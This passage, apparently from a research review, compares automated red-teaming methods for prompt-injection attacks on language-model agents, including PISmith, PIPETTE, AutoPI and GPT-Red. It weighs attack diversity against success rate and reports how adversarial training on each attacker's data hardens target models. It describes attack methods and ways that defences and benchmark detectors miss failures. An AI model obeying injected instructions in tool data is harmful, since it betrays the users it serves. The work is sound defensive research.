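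The grid is therefore the safest choice for failure classes that a tester can name in advance, because no other class can displace them. The other two methods don't limit the search to named classes, but to find a class nobody has thought of, they depend more heavily on a score or distance that happens to register it. Kwon and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming beside their GFlowNets and counted 33 unique attacks, but the comparison is hard to use because they give its success rate as 66% in one place and report 38 successes out of 1,024 in another.

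## Whether broader attacks make the hardened model safer

Novelty bonuses, GFlowNets and grids often lower the attacker's success rate. Whether the added breadth justifies that loss depends on how the tester uses the attacks afterwards. The term "red teaming" doesn't indicate which use is meant, because people now apply it to a wide range of practices, some of which are hard to tell from benchmarking (*Comparison requires valid measurement*, 2026).

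### Three uses of red teaming

Some testers want to show that a target can be broken. *PISmith*, for example, stress-tests defences that have shown promising results. One reliable strategy is enough to refute the claim that a defence stops prompt injection, and a second adds little. But if a narrow attacker finds nothing, the tester learns much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low.

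Other testers want to map a target's failures, for instance to decide what to fix before release. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, explain why a missing strategy matters here. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attacker restricted to class $c$ of techniques. If $\mathcal C$ contains all the classes and an evaluation tries only those in $S$, then

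$$\min_{c\in S}R_c\ \ge\ \min_{c\in\mathcal C}R_c.$$

The evaluation therefore overstates the target's worst-case resistance unless $S$ includes the class of attack the target resists least. In a Google DeepMind test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%. The general attacker was free to use that technique but evidently did not make full use of it.

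A third group of testers wants data for adversarial training. For them, the value of broad attacks depends on how well the target model generalises from its training examples. A repetitive attacker would be good enough if a few examples of one strategy taught the target never to obey instructions in outside data. But if the target learned only to recognise that strategy, training it on thousands of rewordings of the same attack would fix none of its other weaknesses.

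The best attacker for one use can be a poor choice for another. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attempts by language models to break into one computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the system in 85% of its runs, which makes it the better choice for confirming a known vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56% of its 100 runs but took 98 different paths, so the study recommends it for finding as many paths as possible. However, with nearly every run counted as unique, some of those paths may exploit the same flaw.

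### Success and robustness in PIPETTE's study

He et al. tested whether a more successful attacker produces better training data. They took RL-Hammer's and PISmith's successful attacks on the 560 training pairs and trained separate copies of the target on each attacker's set, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). With RL, the target received a reward of 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise. With SFT, it learned to take the same actions when an injection was present as the original model had taken on clean data.

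The test used 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attacks not used in training: ChatInject, TAP and a genetic search. TAP and the genetic search revise their attacks over about 250 attempts per pair. The worst-case success rate is the highest of the three attacks' success rates.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke about twice as many training pairs as RL-Hammer (68.75% against 33.39%). After RL, however, the model trained on PISmith's attacks had a worst-case rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The table gives the worst-case rate for every setting, including models trained the same way on PIPETTE's attacks. The figures in brackets are the share of 97 harmless tasks that the model still completed. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% of these tasks and Llama completed 40.2%.

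| Target and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% (54.6%) | 47.5% (60.8%) | 20.0% (59.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0% (49.5%) | 12.5% (53.6%) | 2.5% (58.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 25.0% (29.9%) | 27.5% (25.8%) | 10.0% (35.1%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 15.0% (15.5%) | 20.0% (16.5%) | 5.0% (29.9%) |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the less robust model in three of the four settings, the exception being Qwen trained by SFT. With 40 test pairs, each broken pair adds 2.5 percentage points, so the gaps between the first two columns are eight pairs, one pair in PISmith's favor, one pair and two pairs. Only the first gap, 20 points, is large. Its rough 95% interval is about −1 to 41 points, which doesn't account for variation between training runs.

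The study therefore shows that a higher success rate in training doesn't guarantee better training data, but it is too small to show that a higher rate makes the data worse. The rates also don't estimate everyday risk, because He and colleagues chose pairs on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen model.

### Separating the attacks from the defence training

He and colleagues' main results come from models that went through their full method. These are the success rates of the two adaptive searches on the same 40 pairs:

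| Target | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

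The models remained useful. Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of harmless tasks after PIPETTE's training, compared with 93.8% before it and 84.5% with SecOPD.

These gains can't be credited to coverage, because PIPETTE changes the defence training as well as the attacks. Its target models learn to check whether outside data contains an attempt to redirect them and whether each planned action serves the user's task. They also receive a per-token reward that favours tokens the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to follow it. The rival defences used different attacks and training methods.

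The rows of the earlier table differ only in the collection of attacks, so the table isolates the effect of the attack data. PIPETTE's collection gave the lowest worst-case rate in all four settings, three to six task pairs below the better of the other two. Models hardened with it also completed a larger share of harmless tasks than both alternatives in three settings and were one percentage point below the best in the fourth, so they did not achieve the lower rate by refusing to work.

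PISmith and PIPETTE are most closely matched on Qwen, where they broke almost the same number of training pairs and PIPETTE collected about 16% more attacks. After RL on PISmith's data, the three unseen attacks broke up to 19 of the 40 test pairs, compared with up to 8 after RL on PIPETTE's data. Success and volume were similar enough that something else about the attacks probably mattered, and variety of strategy is a plausible explanation.

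He and colleagues also kept PIPETTE's attacks fixed and varied the defence training on Qwen3-4B. ChatInject's success rate fell from 46.2% to 3.6% with the outcome reward alone, to 2.4% with the reasoning checks added, and to 1.4% with the token reward as well. The share of harmless tasks completed went from 61.9% to 59.8%, 60.8% and 64.9% across the same stages. Most of the robustness on this test came from ordinary RL on the collected attacks, while the reasoning checks and token reward mainly restored usefulness. The ablation doesn't include RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, so it doesn't measure how much of the first drop required varied data.

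It also does not show that the coverage reward made PIPETTE's collection better, because the attackers also sampled tasks differently. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that low coverage is the only cause of the gap between success and robustness.

### Other evidence on narrow training data

An earlier paper by the same team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), did compare attackers with and without a coverage reward. The team divided each attacker's run into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a fixed dictionary of known strategies explained the attacks.

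| Attacker | Explained by known strategies, first → last phase | ChatInject success after defender training, first → last phase |
|---|---|---|
| Without the coverage reward | 0.80 → 0.86 | 20% → 25% |
| With the coverage reward | 0.78 → 0.66 | 50% → 20% |

The trends favour the reward, because the attacker moved away from known strategies and its attacks became better training data. The absolute results are less persuasive, because the last defender trained with the reward was only five percentage points better than the last one trained without it, and no better than the first one trained without it.

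In the same paper, training on narrow data helped overall but left the model more exposed to one kind of attack. After SFT on a collection that included RL-Hammer's attacks, which clustered around two templates, the average success rate across five unseen families of attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Damianakis and Psounis cite evidence on both sides of this question. In a jailbreak study by Dabas and colleagues, models trained on more attack skills resisted unseen attacks better, even with the same amount of training data. SecAlign trains models on two simple types of attack, yet those models resisted stronger ones in its developers' tests. Adaptive attackers later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign, so this generalisation had limits.

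In OpenAI's largest effort, Wallace and colleagues require an attacker with many styles, so that a model can keep learning from it without a team of specialised attackers. In preliminary runs against a single defender, their attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training it against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

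Wallace and colleagues then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Its resistance rose above 50% on sets of attacks and scenarios left out of training, and reached 89% on one of them. It resisted 95.9% of difficult attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. These are large gains, but they did not train a comparison model on narrower attacks, so it is unknown how much the diversity of the attacks contributed. Many of the tests also use GPT-Red's own attacks, which can't reveal weaknesses that GPT-Red never finds. As a separate check, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 on attacks written by people, and it resisted all of them after they corrected one grading error.

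Lee and colleagues' safety tuning on GFlowNet attacks also suggests that more varied attacks make the hardened model safer, as do the weak spots in Bullwinkel and colleagues' defenders. However, variety was not the only difference in either comparison.

### What the measures of breadth count

Studies that agree on the value of breadth can still disagree about which attacker has it.

| Measure | What it compares | How it can mislead |
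|---|---|---|
| Pairwise embedding distance | Overall meaning of the attacks | A change of topic looks like a new strategy |
| Word overlap | Shared words or word sequences | Rewording looks like a new strategy |
| Strategy labels | Categories assigned by a person or model | The labels may not match the target's weaknesses |
| Explained share of unseen attacks | How well known strategies account for attacks from elsewhere | The result depends on which attacks the tester chose |
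| Robustness after training | How often unseen attacks break the hardened model | The result also depends on the defence training |

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that word frequencies and embeddings may miss meaningful differences in strategy. In a constructed example, attacker A writes four attacks that use one strategy on four topics, and attacker B writes four that use four strategies on one topic. Suppose that topic accounts for 80% of each embedding's squared length and strategy for the other 20%, that different topics point in perpendicular directions, and that different strategies do too. Any two of A's attacks then have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and any two of B's have 0.8, so a diversity measure based on this similarity would rate A's attacks as more diverse even though they all use the same strategy.

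| Measure | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Groups, if attacks with a similarity above 0.7 count as one | 4 | 1 |
| Strategy labels | 1 | 4 |

A is four times as diverse as B by embedding distance, but the ratio reverses when diversity is measured by strategy labels. The second row resembles Kwon and colleagues' count of unique attacks and uses the same threshold. Tava's measure of retained diversity compares attacks on the same goal, which removes some differences in topic but not differences due to irrelevant padding.

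The labels can be wrong too. If all four of B's strategies work because the target obeys any instruction in a tool's output, B has found only one failure class. A defender that learned from one strategy to ignore such instructions might resist all four.

Damianakis and Psounis found that one attacker can succeed more often than another while using fewer techniques. Their attacker, AutoPI, uses a language model without reinforcement learning to write an attack for every entry in a catalogue of 34 prompt-injection techniques, then revise those that fail. They compared it with CtH, which is trained by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which reuses a library of strategies. With equal computing budgets against Qwen3.6-35B, CtH broke 84.1% of AgentDojo scenarios and AutoPI broke 42.9%. But AutoPI's successful attacks used 31 of the 34 techniques, while CtH's used 21 even with a larger budget.

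AutoPI has an advantage in this count because the same catalogue guided its search. To limit this bias, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attack without being shown which attacker produced it. They also compared samples of 98 successes from each attacker, because more successes provide more chances to show a new technique. AutoPI's lead shrank in these samples, which contained 22.9 techniques for AutoPI, 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for CtH. PIMiner matched AutoPI on embedding distance over all scenarios with one encoder and beat it with another. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender, so it remains unknown which collection would have made a model safer.

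*CoFiBreak* (2026) also compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. On three frontier models, its attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as the rival attacker SEMA. The embedding score had not shown this difference. The models failed under different strategies, so testing with a narrow attacker that works well on one model can underestimate another's weaknesses.

Success and breadth don't always conflict. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the more successful trained attackers also produced more varied successful attacks, as measured by embedding similarity. But an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than theirs.

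For adversarial training, the model's robustness after training is the measure closest to what the tester wants, but it depends on the training method as well as the attacks. In the PIPETTE study, RL made Qwen more robust when it used RL-Hammer's collection of attacks than when it used PISmith's, while SFT on the same two collections reversed the order.

### Planted failures

None of these measures gives true coverage, because the total number of failure classes is unknown. AutoPI's 31 out of 34 is a share of the techniques in a catalogue. Some of the missing techniques may not work on that target, and the target may have weaknesses that the catalogue omits. Similarly, a count may stop rising because the target has no more failures or because the attacker has stopped finding them.

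A tester can plant a known number of failures, for instance by training a target model to misbehave under 20 chosen conditions. If an attacker finds 12 of them, it has covered 60% of the planted failures, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The tester can also see which failures the attacker missed and test whether an attacker trained with a different reward finds them. If two differently worded attacks trigger the same planted failure, the tester can check whether a diversity measure counts them as one failure or two.

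*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) applies the idea to software checks. Its researchers planted 61 defects in six classes, and automatic checks stopped 47 of them, or 77%. But the checks stopped all 39 defects in one class and none of the ten in two others. The researchers could then close those gaps.

Planted failures can test the judge as well as the attacker. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in mobile apps, researchers replayed 24 known exploits without an AI agent, and the benchmark's detectors caught 19. An agent that found one of the other five would have received no credit, and a tester looking only at its score would have blamed the agent.

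MobileCybench cautions that this measures coverage of known effects, not every vulnerability in an app. The same limit applies to planted failures in a language model. Failures that a tester can think of and train into a target may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so an attacker that finds every planted failure may still miss natural ones.
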